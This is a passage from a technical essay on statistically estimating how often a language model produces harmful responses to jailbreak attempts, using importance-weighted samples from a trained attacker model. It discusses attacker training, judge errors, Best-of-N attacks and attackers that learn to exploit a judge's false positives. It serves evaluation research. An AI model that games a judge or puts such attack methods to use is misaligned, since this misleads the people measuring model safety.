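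An unbiased estimate of P(x), the numerator of the weight, gives an unbiased weight, provided the estimate's errors are unrelated to whether the response is harmful. *Marginal sequential Monte Carlo for doubly intractable models* (2017) uses this property for importance sampling when the target density can only be estimated. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024) describes software that builds separate unbiased estimators for a density and for its reciprocal.

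### Reasoning, revision and filters

Suppose an attacker revises its prompt for a fixed number of rounds, producing a history h of drafts and replies before the final prompt x. The attacker writes x with a known probability Q(x|h), so the tester can use P(x)/Q(x|h) as the weight. This is the full weight P(x)r(h|x) / [Q(h)Q(x|h)] with r(h|x) set to Q(h). The tester doesn't need the probabilities of the target's earlier replies, because they are part of Q(h), which cancels.

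The number of rounds must not depend on whether a draft works. An attacker that stops when a draft works is more likely to end on a prompt with a high f(x), so its distribution over final prompts depends on the failure probabilities the test is meant to measure.

The same shortcut works for hidden reasoning, but it can be very inefficient. Suppose the reasoning selects one of two disguises with equal probability and the attacker always follows its plan. Weighting by P(x)/Q(x|z) then yields only half the failure rate on average, because half of r's probability is on a plan that could not have produced the prompt. If the attacker departs from its plan once in a million prompts, the estimate is unbiased again, but half its expected value comes from those rare departures. Lew and colleagues note that such estimators are infamous for potentially infinite variance when r is a broad prior.

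To get a better r, the tester can run the attacker many times and train a second language model to reconstruct the reasoning behind each prompt from the prompt itself. This model must be fixed before the test begins, and it must not produce reasoning that the attacker's truncation rules out.

Errors in r accumulate over long reasoning texts. If r diverges from the true distribution by only 0.02 per token, the divergence totals 10 over 500 tokens, and the e^D rule for sample size implies about 22,000 times as many attempts. Lew and colleagues saw a similar problem when a learned model had to reconstruct a chain of simulation steps. A bound that should have improved as the chain grew began to worsen after 15 to 25 steps. Following many candidate paths at once prevented this.

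A filter is easier to handle if it judges each draft separately by a fixed rule. The tester fixes the number of drafts in advance, gives each rejected draft a value of zero, and divides by the number of drafts instead of the number of prompts sent. The weights use the probabilities before filtering, so the tester doesn't need to know the acceptance rate. A filter that keeps the best of several drafts is harder, because the weight's denominator is then the probability of selecting x, which depends on the other drafts.

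Some commercial interfaces return neither token probabilities nor the reasoning text, so the tester cannot calculate even Q(x, z). Estimating a prompt's probability by counting repeats doesn't help, since a long prompt may never come up twice. The tester can instead train an open-weight model on prompts from the closed attacker and draw the test prompts from that model. Its probabilities are exact even if it imitates the closed attacker badly. As long as it covers the prompts on which the target can fail, poor imitation affects only the variance of the estimate.

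### One text, many token strings

If the target receives text and not tokens, even a simple attacker can produce the same prompt in more than one way. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, has one standard or "canonical" way of splitting each text, but a language model can generate the same text through other token strings. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, calculate that the tokens of Llama 2 can spell their paper's abstract in more than 10²⁶⁷ ways. They also prove that finding the exact total probability of a text, summed over all its token strings, is #P-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

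A prompt's canonical tokenization usually has nearly all of its probability. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) found that ignoring the other tokenizations changes the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5 per cent in most cases, though by more for text with long, complex words. However, a small relative error in the log-probability can cause a large error in the importance weight. If a prompt has a log-probability of −150, an error of 0.5 per cent is 0.75, which changes the weight by a factor of 2.1.

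Geh and colleagues found exceptions, such as "Hypnopaturist", whose canonical split had only 0.04 per cent of the word's probability while another split had 99.5 per cent. Non-canonical output becomes more common as the generated text gets longer. Most of it is not English, and a large share is code or languages that use Unicode characters. Attackers that disguise requests in codes or unusual languages may therefore produce non-canonical output more often than ordinary users.

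A tester who saves only the text, tokenizes it again and scores the canonical token string will make the importance weight's denominator too small. For "Hypnopaturist", the weight would be 2,500 times too large.

If P and Q are language models with the same tokeniser, the tester can avoid the problem by treating each token string as a separate prompt. The weight is P's probability for the token string that the attacker wrote, divided by Q's. The estimate is unbiased for text generated by P, because f depends only on the text.

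When the tokenisers differ, the tester can use an extended weight in which r puts all its probability on the canonical string v*. Draws in canonical form get a weight of P(x)/Q(v*), and the rest get zero but still count as attempts. The tester then doesn't need to sum over token strings, but the variance is high for texts that the attacker rarely generates in canonical form.

P(x) may also need a sum over token strings. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, point out that scoring only the canonical string of each text can give probabilities that add up to less than 1. The total, Z, is the share of the model's output that is canonical. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, but only for the model's canonical output. To keep the original distribution, the tester can estimate the full sum by sampling token strings, as Chirkova and colleagues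 and *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) do. Because the estimate is in the numerator, it doesn't bias the weight.

### Probabilities for ordinary prompts

If the tester knows P only through logged prompts, estimating P is a bigger difficulty than tokenisation. A language model fitted to the log is least reliable for rare prompts, because training mostly rewards accuracy on common ones. In the four-class example, a log of 100,000 prompts would contain about nine from class C and one from class D. If the fitted model gave class C twice its true probability, the estimated failure rate would rise by 42 per cent.

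A classifier can estimate the weight without either probability. The tester combines N_P logged prompts with N_Q attacker prompts and trains the classifier to predict which source each came from. If c(x) is the probability that x came from the log, Bayes' rule gives

c(x) = N_P P(x) / [N_P P(x) + N_Q Q(x)].

The odds are therefore c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = (N_P/N_Q) · P(x)/Q(x), and rearranging gives

w(x) = (N_Q/N_P) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

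This works with hidden reasoning, filters and closed interfaces, because the classifier only needs the prompts. But the formula is exact only for a perfect classifier, and errors in c(x) carry over into the estimate. If the classifier learns to recognise attack prompts by a superficial feature, such as punctuation, it will give them odds close to zero, and the estimated failure rate will also be close to zero.

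The size of the log also limits precision. Suppose a classifier identifies the four classes perfectly and learns their weights from a million logged prompts and a very large number of attacker prompts. The log would contain about 90 class C prompts and 10 class D prompts. Random variation in the class counts alone would give the estimated failure rate a relative standard error of about 6 per cent, however many attempts the attacker made. Running the target on all million logged prompts would give an error of about 15 per cent, so the classifier still helps, and it doesn't require the target to answer the logged prompts. The shortage of rare prompts would also limit a fitted language model, unless it could generalise correctly from common ones.

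The third option is to use a distribution whose probabilities are exact by construction, such as the fill-in-the-blank template described earlier. Wu and Hilton choose every token independently from a stated distribution, so P(x) is the product of the token probabilities. Eshra and colleagues draw a random point from a Gaussian distribution and convert it into a prompt by choosing the nearest tokens in another language model's embedding space. The probability of each prompt is the total Gaussian probability of the points that convert to it, including those that produce different token strings for the same text. They use this to measure excessively long and repetitive responses, not jailbreaks.

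Eshra and colleagues describe their results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. A fitted language model or a classifier comes closer to real traffic, but the resulting weights are only approximately right. The choice depends on whether the tester wants to compare models under a fixed distribution or predict a rate in deployment.

### How training narrows an attacker

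Exact probabilities don't help much if the attacker hardly ever writes an important kind of prompt. Training for success alone makes this likely. The average reward, Σ Q(x)R(x), is highest when Q puts all its probability on the prompts with the highest reward, so covering other prompts doesn't increase it. Even if two prompts succeed equally often, the one the attacker writes more often gets more training updates, which can make the other increasingly rare.

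A common remedy is to penalise the attacker for moving away from P. Wu and Hilton note that if training maximises the average score s(x) minus T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, the best Q is proportional to P(x)exp(s(x)/T). This Q gives a nonzero probability to every prompt that P can produce, but the result depends heavily on the score and on T. The table applies the formula to the four-class example.

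| Training goal | Class B share | Attack success rate | Attempts for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 50% | None suffices: 88% too low |
| s = f, T = 0.03 | 0.01% | 50% | 180 million |
| s = f, T = 0.065 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.1 million |
| s = ½ log f, T = 1 | 93% | 1.8% | 25,000 |

Counting takes 2.3 million attempts. With s = f, an attacker with an excellent success rate can therefore need nearly 80 times as many attempts as using no attacker, and even the best value of T only halves the number of attempts. Class B fails once in a thousand attempts, so its score is barely higher than that of class A, which never fails. Scoring prompts by ½ log f fixes this, because Q is then proportional to P(x)√f(x), the best proposal. In practice, the tester has to use a prediction of f.

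Generative flow networks offer another way to train for coverage. They learn to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of searching for the output with the highest reward. For prompts written token by token, one version of the training minimises

[log Z + log Q(x) − log R(x)]²,

where Z is a constant that the network learns at the same time. If the attacker writes a successful prompt more often than its reward justifies, this loss lowers the prompt's probability. Training for success alone would keep raising it. Since Q(x) can still be computed token by token, incomplete training doesn't bias the weights.

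Diversity helps only if the reward takes ordinary use into account. Suppose 1,000 strange prompts and one ordinary prompt always succeed, and the ordinary one is as common under P as all the strange ones combined. With R(x) = f(x), the ordinary prompt would get one attempt in 1,001, although it accounts for half the failures. With R(x) = P(x)√f(x), it would get half the attempts. Even then, the network can only balance the kinds of prompt that come up in training, which may never include a rare disguise.

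## How much does error in the weights bias the estimate?

With a learned attacker, the weights are often slightly wrong because of rounding, a hidden sampling step or a poor model of what ordinary users write. The effect on the estimate depends on which prompts have the wrong weights and whether the errors are mostly in the same direction.

### The bias formula

Suppose the tester multiplies the result on prompt x by w(x)(1 + ε(x)) instead of w(x). The relative error ε(x) is 0.1 if the weight is 10 per cent too large and −0.5 if it is half what it should be. As long as the support condition holds, putting this weight into the earlier proof gives

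E[μ̂] = Σ Q(x) w(x) [1 + ε(x)] f(x) = μ + Σ P(x) f(x) ε(x).

The last sum is the bias, which is the average of f(x)ε(x) under P, so an error in the weight of a prompt that never produces a failure has no effect. Dividing the bias by μ gives the relative bias, which is the average of ε(x) over the failures that occur in ordinary use.

In the four-class example, halving class C's weight removes half of its 1.80 × 10⁻⁵ contribution and lowers the estimate by 21 per cent. Halving B's weight lowers it by 23 per cent, and halving D's by 6 per cent. Halving A's weight does not change the estimate, although A makes up 98 per cent of ordinary prompts.

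Errors in different weights can also cancel. If class B's weight were 45 per cent too large and C's were half its true value, the estimate would be almost exactly right, but only for this model. Suppose a second model fails as often as the first on C and D but never on B. The same weights would make its estimate 39 per cent too low, and the tester would conclude that it fails a third as often as the first model, when it actually fails about half as often. An error that multiplies every weight by the same constant doesn't distort such a comparison, because it cancels from the ratio.

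Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, derive the same formula for a different problem. They estimate how well a new rule for choosing advertisements would do from records of an old rule's choices, weighting each record by the inverse of the old rule's probability of making that choice. The size of the bias is the average product of the true reward and the relative error in the weight.

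### Noise and systematic error

Some errors vary each time the tester computes a weight, for example when the tester estimates P(x) by sampling token strings. If such an error averages zero for each prompt and is unrelated to the verdict, it adds variance but no bias, as with the extended weights for hidden reasoning.

If the relative error in the weights has variance v, the mean square of each weighted result is multiplied by 1 + v. In the four-class example, noise in the weights with a standard deviation of 50 per cent would raise the number of attempts needed for a 10 per cent error in the estimate from 86,000 to about 108,000.

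A systematic error, by contrast, recurs whenever the same prompt appears. If the software always computes a prompt's probability under Q as 80 per cent of its true value, that prompt's weight will be 25 per cent too large in every test. Systematic errors can look random across prompts, and they may largely cancel if the failures are spread over thousands of prompts, but they can't if one disguise accounts for most of the failures.

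A small average error in the weights over all prompts is weak evidence that the bias is small. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes a similar problem in training. While Qwen3-1.7B was being trained, one program wrote the responses and another recomputed their probabilities. For the first 700 steps, averaged measures of the difference in log-probability stayed close to those of a run without the mismatch, even though the training reward had already fallen from about 0.87 to 0.40. Positive and negative differences had partly cancelled in the average, while the distortion differed between responses that scored above and below average. In a jailbreak test, errors related to success would likewise not show up in an average over all prompts.

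### Errors in the logarithm

Language models output log-probabilities, so an error can be treated as a term Z added to log w(x). The tester's weight is then w(x)e^Z. Even if Z averages zero, the error in the weight doesn't. For instance, if Z is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the weight is either 2.72 or 0.37 times its true value, and on average it is 1.54 times its true value.

If the weight of each failing prompt is off by a factor of e^Z, where Z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ², the expected estimate is too high by a factor of e^(σ²/2), the average of e^Z. This factor is 1.005 for σ = 0.1, 1.13 for σ = 0.5, 1.65 for σ = 1 and 7.4 for σ = 2.

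The tester could divide the estimate by e^(σ²/2), but this relies on a normal distribution, and a few extreme errors can dominate the average. Yu and colleagues measured the difference d between two programs' log-odds for the same token in a trained mixture-of-experts model. The average of e^d was 7.07, and the average of its square was 9.2 million. A normal distribution centred on zero that matched the first figure would give only about 2,500 for the second. (The effect on the token probabilities themselves is smaller.)

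Errors in Q(x) don't usually average zero in the logarithm anyway. If the attacker samples from Q but the tester scores its prompts with a slightly different distribution Q′, the average error in log w over the attacker's prompts is

Σ Q(x) log[Q(x)/Q′(x)],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from Q′ and is never negative. Scoring with the wrong distribution therefore tends to make the weights too large, although the failing prompts may be an exception.

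### How errors build up over a prompt

Because log w(x) is a sum over tokens, the errors at each token add up. An error of 0.02 nats (units of natural logarithm) changes one token's factor by about 2 per cent. If every token in a 100-token prompt has an error of this size with the same sign, the errors total 2 nats and change the weight by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

If each token's error is instead equally likely to be +0.02 or −0.02, independently of the others, most of them cancel.

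| Prompt length | All errors +0.02 | Random signs, average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.5 times too large | 0.4% too large |
| 100 tokens | 7.4 times too large | 2% too large |
| 200 tokens | 55 times too large | 4% too large |

The direction of the errors thus matters far more than their typical size. Ignoring truncation, for instance, produces errors with a single sign.

*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves a general version for sequences of decisions. If the tester's probability for each decision is off by at most a fixed percentage, the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, and no better general bound is possible. The proof uses a tree with two branches at every step, where the sampler chooses a branch at random and the rule under evaluation always takes the same one. If the tester underestimates that branch's probability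 by 2 per cent of its value at each of 100 steps, the weight is 1/0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 7.5, times its correct value.

### Putting limits on the failure rate

A tester seldom knows ε(x), but may be able to argue that no weight is wrong by more than some factor Γ. (Here Γ is an ordinary number of at least 1, not the gamma function.) Suppose that, for every prompt that can fail under P,

1/Γ ≤ 1 + ε(x) ≤ Γ.

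Multiplying through by P(x)f(x) and adding up over all prompts gives

μ/Γ ≤ E[μ̂] ≤ Γμ.

The true rate lies between E[μ̂]/Γ and Γ·E[μ̂]. Γ alone doesn't give narrower limits, because every weight could be wrong by the full factor of Γ in the same direction.

For example, suppose the failing prompts have at most 50 tokens, and the tester trusts log P(x) − log Q(x) to within 0.02 nats per token. Then Γ is e¹, or about 2.7. An estimate of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative standard error of 10 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing the lower end by Γ and multiplying the upper end by Γ widens this to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Even with unlimited attempts, the range would run from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, so more accurate probabilities would help more here than additional attempts.

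The range narrows if the tester can justify a separate Γ for each kind of prompt. In the four-class example, if all the weights may be wrong by a factor of 3, the expected estimate can lie from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. If class B's weight is exact and only C's and D's may be wrong by that factor, the range is 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.9 × 10⁻⁵.

Justifying Γ is the hard part. Scoring the successful prompts with a second program reveals where the two programs disagree, but not errors they share. It also provides no information about failing prompts that were never sampled.

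### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The self-normalised estimate, described earlier, removes an unknown constant from the weights at the cost of a bias of order 1/n, but errors that vary from prompt to prompt remain. As n grows, the estimate approaches

μ · (1 + average of ε over failures) / (1 + average of ε over P).

If every prompt has 100 tokens and every weight is e² ≈ 7.4 times too large, the errors in the numerator and denominator cancel. If failing prompts have 100 tokens and ordinary ones have 50, the same error per token multiplies the numerator by e² and the denominator by e, so the estimate is e ≈ 2.7 times too high.

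Self-normalising can also increase the error, because weights on harmless prompts now affect the result. Halving class A's weight leaves the ordinary estimate unchanged, but it reduces the average weight to 0.51, so the self-normalised estimate is 96 per cent too high.

The method also puts a floor under the variance, which Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, derives from a large-sample approximation. If every prompt either always fails or never does, the variance is approximately

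(1/n) Σ Q(x) w(x)² [f(x) − μ]².

A mean square is never smaller than the square of the mean, so the sum is at least

[Σ Q(x) w(x) |f(x) − μ|]² = [Σ P(x) |f(x) − μ|]².

Under P, failing prompts have total probability μ and lie at a distance of 1 − μ from the average. The others have total probability 1 − μ and lie at a distance of μ. The sum on the right is therefore μ(1 − μ) + (1 − μ)μ = 2μ(1 − μ), and the variance can't fall below

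4μ²(1 − μ)²/n.

For a rare failure, the self-normalised estimate has a relative standard error of at least 2/√n. Reducing that error to 10 per cent takes at least 400 attempts, whereas ordinary importance sampling with a perfect attacker would need only one. Owen notes that the best proposal for a self-normalised estimate draws failing prompts exactly half the time. The other half must represent the rest of P, because the tester also estimates the sum in the denominator.

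In practice, 400 attempts would be very few, and coverage of ordinary prompts matters more than the floor. The example's attacker writes class A prompts 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, the self-normalised estimate needs about 88,000 attempts for a 10 per cent error, and the ordinary estimate needs about 86,000. If the attacker wrote class A prompts only 0.1 per cent of the time, and the other classes increased proportionally to make up the difference, the self-normalised estimate would need about 178,000 attempts and the ordinary one about 82,000.

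A tester can avoid the floor by estimating the numerator and denominator from different samples. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, develops one way to do this. Suppose the tester knows only P_u(x), which is P(x) multiplied by an unknown constant. Define

F = Σ P_u(x) f(x) and S = Σ P_u(x) [1 − f(x)].

Then μ = F/(F + S), because the constant cancels. The tester estimates F from weighted attacker prompts and S from weighted prompts drawn from a second proposal. If outcomes are fixed, the variance of each estimate can in principle be arbitrarily close to zero. But the ideal proposal for S is P with the failing prompts removed, which is almost P itself when failures are rare. If the tester can't sample from something close to P, the estimate of S may be the imprecise one.

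### Clipping large weights

Another remedy is to replace every weight above a cap b with b, so that no single success can dominate. Clipping is a deliberate error with a known sign. It changes the expected estimate by

−Σ Q(x) f(x) [w(x) − b], summed over prompts with w(x) > b.

Among the four classes, a cap of 0.01 lowers the weight of failures only in class B, from 0.0796 to 0.01. The table gives the bias and the root-mean-square error (which combines bias and variance) as percentages of μ.

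| Cap on the weight | Bias | Error, 1,000 attempts | Error, 10,000 attempts | Error, 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93% | 29% | 9% |
| 0.04 | −23% | 52% | 27% | 24% |
| 0.01 | −41% | 42% | 41% | 41% |

Clipping the weights more than halves the estimate's error in the smallest test, but in larger tests the bias it adds soon outweighs the benefit. The estimate is consistent only if the cap on the weights rises with the sample size n.

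Even at 1,000 attempts, the improvement from clipping doesn't help a tester who mainly worries about reporting too low a rate. In the 78 per cent of such tests without a class B success, the estimate is already too low and clipping doesn't change it. Clipping only lowers the few high estimates that made the procedure right on average.

The tester can easily estimate the bias from clipping, because they know how much weight clipping removed from each success. But adding those amounts back restores the unclipped estimate, with all its variance. The estimated bias is still worth reporting because it shows how much of the unclipped estimate depended on a few large weights.

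Clipping is common in reinforcement learning, where different programs can compute different probabilities for the same token and exact correction can make training unstable. Yu and colleagues cap only large ratios, because a ratio below 1 can't make the variance explode. They found that raising small ratios as well lowered accuracy on test problems. Their cap is 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability and λ sets the overall strictness, so it is lower for more probable tokens. With a single fixed cap, most of the bias would come from improbable tokens, which are common in oddly worded jailbreak prompts.

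But a method that works for training may not suit estimating a failure rate. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* points out that weighting by the ratio for one token and weighting by the product of the ratios over the whole sequence give unbiased estimates of different quantities. The ratio for one token corrects for the probability of that token given the text before it, but not for the probability of that text. A failure rate over whole prompts needs the product, and capping each ratio before multiplying compounds the bias. If the ratios were independent and the cap lowered the average of each by 1 per cent, a 100-token prompt would keep only 37 per cent of its expected weight.

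### Adding a prediction of failure

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a predictor g(x), which guesses the probability that prompt x will get a harmful response. The tester draws m prompts X′ⱼ from P and runs only the predictor on them, then draws n prompts Xᵢ from the attacker and runs the target model. Write ŵ for the possibly wrong weights. The estimate is

μ̂ = (1/m) Σ g(X′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ ŵ(Xᵢ) [Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ)].

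The first part is the predicted failure rate under P, and the second corrects it using real results. Their expected values are Σ P(x)g(x) and Σ P(x)[1 + ε(x)][f(x) − g(x)]. In the total, g cancels except where it multiplies ε, so the bias is

Σ P(x) ε(x) [f(x) − g(x)].

The bias is zero if either the weights or the predictions are exactly right. When both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* proves this for the case where the tester fixes the weights and predictions independently of the test data, for example by training the predictor on a separate sample. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) notes that the method reduces to plain weighting if every prediction is set to zero, and to the predictor alone if every weight is set to zero.

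If class C's weight is half its true value, the plain estimate is 21 per cent too low. A predictor that gives class C a failure probability of 0.15 instead of 0.2, and is right about the other classes, reduces the error to 5 per cent.

This protection makes errors on class A matter again. Suppose the predictor gives every harmless prompt a failure probability of 0.0001, normally an excellent prediction. With correct weights, the second part of the estimate removes the excess. But if class A's weight is half its true value, the bias is 0.98 × (−0.5) × (−0.0001), or 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. That is larger than the failure rate itself, whereas plain weighting would have no bias in this case. Rounding very small predictions down to zero reduces this risk, but it also removes the correction for prompts that do fail about that rarely.

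The method also needs prompts from P. With perfect predictions in the four-class example, the first part alone requires about 330,000 of them for a 10 per cent error. The target model doesn't have to answer these, but it still has to answer about 86,000 of the attacker's prompts, almost as many as before. Nearly all the variance comes from whether a class B prompt fails on a particular attempt, which can't be predicted from the prompt alone.

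Dudík and colleagues compared the methods on nine classification datasets. For each example, they revealed the result for only one randomly chosen label, and they repeated this 500 times. The predictor alone had a large bias. Weighting and the doubly robust estimate had none, and the doubly robust estimate had the lower variance of the two. Because the sampling probabilities were known exactly, this comparison shows the gain in precision but doesn't test the protection against wrong weights.

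### Can estimated weights be better than true ones?

A well-known result in causal inference seems to suggest that a tester doesn't need to know Q exactly. The result concerns weights based on the propensity score, which is the probability that a person receives a treatment given characteristics such as age. In *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003) show that weights based on an estimated score can give a more precise estimate of the treatment's average effect than weights based on the true score.

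In their simplest example, a researcher wants the average of some outcome in a population with two groups but observes each person's outcome only with probability ½, so the true weight is 2. Suppose one group has 100 people and the researcher observes 60 of them. With the true weight, they count as 120 people. If the researcher instead estimates the weight from the observed share, 60/100, each person gets a weight of 100/60 and the group counts as 100 people, its actual size. The estimated weights therefore correct a chance overcount that the true weights leave in. *Semi-supervised learning and the question of true versus estimated propensity scores* (2020) gives the same explanation.

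Hirano and colleagues calculate that using the true weights instead of estimated ones adds the average of the squared group means to the variance. If 90 per cent of people in both groups have the outcome, the variance (before dividing by the sample size) is 0.99 with true weights and 0.18 with estimated ones. If one person in 100,000 has the outcome, the squared mean is 10⁻¹⁰ and the rest of the variance is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, so estimating the weights makes almost no difference.

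For jailbreaks, the equivalent is to replace Q(x) with the share of attempts in which the attacker wrote x. In the two-prompt example, if the disguised prompt always failed, the estimate would be exactly 0.0001 in every test that included it. With true weights, the estimate would vary with the number of times the disguised prompt came up. But in the four-class example, using the observed share of each class would reduce the 86,000 attempts by only about 30, because the variance comes from rare failures within class B, not from variation in the number of class B prompts.

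Observed shares don't work for long prompts. If all n sampled prompts are different, each has an observed share of 1/n and a weight of nP(x). The estimate is then the total probability under P of the sampled prompts that failed, as though no other prompt could fail.

Fitting a model to the attacker's prompts avoids this only if the model can represent the attacker's sampling rule. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) applies a general theorem to sequences of decisions. Under this theorem, the fitted weights have lower variance in large samples if the true sampling rule belongs to the family being fitted. An attacker with hidden reasoning and a filter may not belong to any family the tester can fit, and the misfit would then cause a systematic error that builds up token by token.

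Hirano and colleagues' theorem for continuous characteristics also requires propensities that stay above a fixed positive minimum and are smooth enough to have at least seven times as many derivatives as there are characteristics. If each prompt were described by 1,000 numbers, the propensities would need 7,000 derivatives. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker that writes some prompts with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

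The advantage also depends on estimating the weights from the *same* sample that the tester is weighting, because it comes from correcting chance variation in that sample. Errors from rounding, a mismatch between programs, or a model fitted to someone else's prompts are unrelated to that variation, so they bring no comparable benefit.

A tester who knows the true probabilities can get a similar gain without replacing them with estimates. *Semi-supervised learning and the question of true versus estimated propensity scores* shows that using regression to adjust for the chance imbalance makes the true propensities efficient too. Owen describes a related adjustment for a defensive mixture Q_λ = (1 − λ)Q + λP. The ratio Q(x)/Q_λ(x) has an expected value of exactly 1 under the mixture, so the tester can subtract a fixed multiple of its deviation from 1 without biasing the estimate. With the best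 multiple, the variance is no higher than the tester would get from either component alone, using only that component's share of the attempts. Choosing the multiple by regression on the same sample biases the estimate slightly but adds no error to the weights.

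## What if the judge of success makes mistakes?

The estimates so far have treated the judge's verdict as the truth. Suppose instead that the judge flags a truly harmful response with probability t, its true positive rate, and a harmless one with probability φ, its false positive rate. Prompt x then gets a positive verdict with probability t f(x) + φ[1 − f(x)]. Exact weights average this over P, so the expected estimate is

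tμ + φ(1 − μ).

In the four-class example, μ is 4.29 × 10⁻⁵. If t = 0.9 and φ = 10⁻⁴, the expected estimate is 3.86 × 10⁻⁵ + 1.00 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.39 × 10⁻⁴, which is about 3.2 times μ. The table shows the results for the same judge at other failure rates.

| True failure rate μ | Expected estimate ÷ μ | Share of positive verdicts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.91 | 1.1% |
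| 0.1% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 4.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 | 72% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10.9 | 92% |

Missed failures remove a fixed proportion of μ, here a tenth, however rare failures are. False positives come from harmless responses, and nearly all responses are harmless when μ is small, so they add about φ whatever μ is. An addition of 10⁻⁴ is invisible next to 20 per cent and ten times as large as 10⁻⁵. (At 0.1 per cent the two errors happen to cancel.)

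In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula to estimate how often Pinterest users see posts that break the rules. Their system oversamples risky posts, has a language model label them, and reweights the results. False positives dominate when violations are rare, so the team tunes the labelling prompt mainly to avoid them.

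Showing that a judge is good enough takes a lot of labour. In the example, people would have to check about 700,000 harmless responses and find no false positives to establish with 95 per cent confidence that φ is below a tenth of μ.

### False positives with large weights

A single test would probably not reveal the factor of 3.2. In 10,000 attempts the attacker writes about 500 class A prompts, and in 95 per cent of tests the judge flags none of the responses to them. The estimates from those tests average about 5 per cent below the true failure rate, μ. But each class A prompt has a weight of 19.6, so one false positive on a response to such a prompt adds 46 times μ to the estimate.

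These rare, heavily weighted errors also make sampling with the attacker less efficient than naive Monte Carlo. Estimating the rate of positive verdicts to within 10 per cent would take about 10 million attempts with the attacker, compared with 720,000 with naive Monte Carlo. This is because most positive verdicts in ordinary use would come from class A prompts, which the attacker rarely writes.

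### Attackers that learn from the judge

An attacker trained on the judge's verdicts gets the same reward for a harmless answer that is wrongly flagged as for a real failure. If the judge tends to flag harmless answers that mention a weapon or open with an enthusiastic "Sure", the attacker will learn to elicit such answers.

The weights undo part of this because, for any attacker that covers P, the expected estimate depends on the judge's average error rates over ordinary responses. An attacker that fools the judge more often therefore doesn't add further bias, but it does inflate the unweighted attack success rate and use up attempts on prompts from which we learn nothing about real failures.

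It also makes earlier checks of the judge misleading. Suppose one response in 10,000 in ordinary use is a harmless answer in an odd style, and the judge wrongly flags half of these. These false positives add 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the expected estimate, which is more than μ. A check on 1,000 ordinary responses would have a 90 per cent chance of including no answers in this style, and so of not revealing the errors. The attacker might then elicit mostly answers in this style, and most of its successes would be false.

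### How accurate are judges on responses to attacks?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels. The team ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. People rated the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They saw only responses that a judge fine-tuned for the StrongREJECT benchmark had already flagged, and rated 1,437 of them (22 per cent) as harmful.

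The team then tried four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. On average the judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier was right about 45 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests, and 58 per cent of a larger Gemma model's. A vote among judges would not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Three of the judges were right about 51 to 59 per cent of all responses, but only 17 to 30 per cent of those that all the others had misjudged.

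These figures describe hard cases, because obvious refusals never reached the human raters. A judge could therefore score 50 per cent here and still have a low φ over all responses. The data also can't show how many harmful responses the StrongREJECT judge missed.

The study's evidence that attacks exploit judges is strongest for attacks that select from many responses. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed. The evidence is weaker for attacks that optimise a prompt step by step, including one that trains directly on the judge's output. Neither human ratings nor judge scores rose consistently as these attacks progressed.

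Judges can also miss successful jailbreaks. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same 900 responses from each of two models and asked them to label each response as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. For one model, the share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0 to 24.8 per cent, depending on the judge. For the other, the judge Llama-3.1-8B labelled no responses as compliance, yet agreed with the reference judge on 78.0 per cent of them because most were clear refusals. The smaller judges usually labelled compliant answers as evasion, especially when the attack had presented the answer as fiction or history. Human raters found more compliance than the reference judge did (27.1 against 16.5 per cent for one model, 28.2 against 14.9 for the other).

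*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing only the style of the output can raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points, and that deliberately manipulating the output made some judges miss every harmful response.

No single factor could correct for errors that vary this much in size and direction. Tests on attacks also don't measure the φ in the formula, which for rare failures depends mainly on responses to benign prompts. For instance, *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares judges with reference labels on responses to 8,877 adversarial queries, but its dataset has no separate set of benign queries.

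### Inverting the formula

If the tester knows both error rates, the formula can be solved for μ. Writing v for the rate of positive verdicts,

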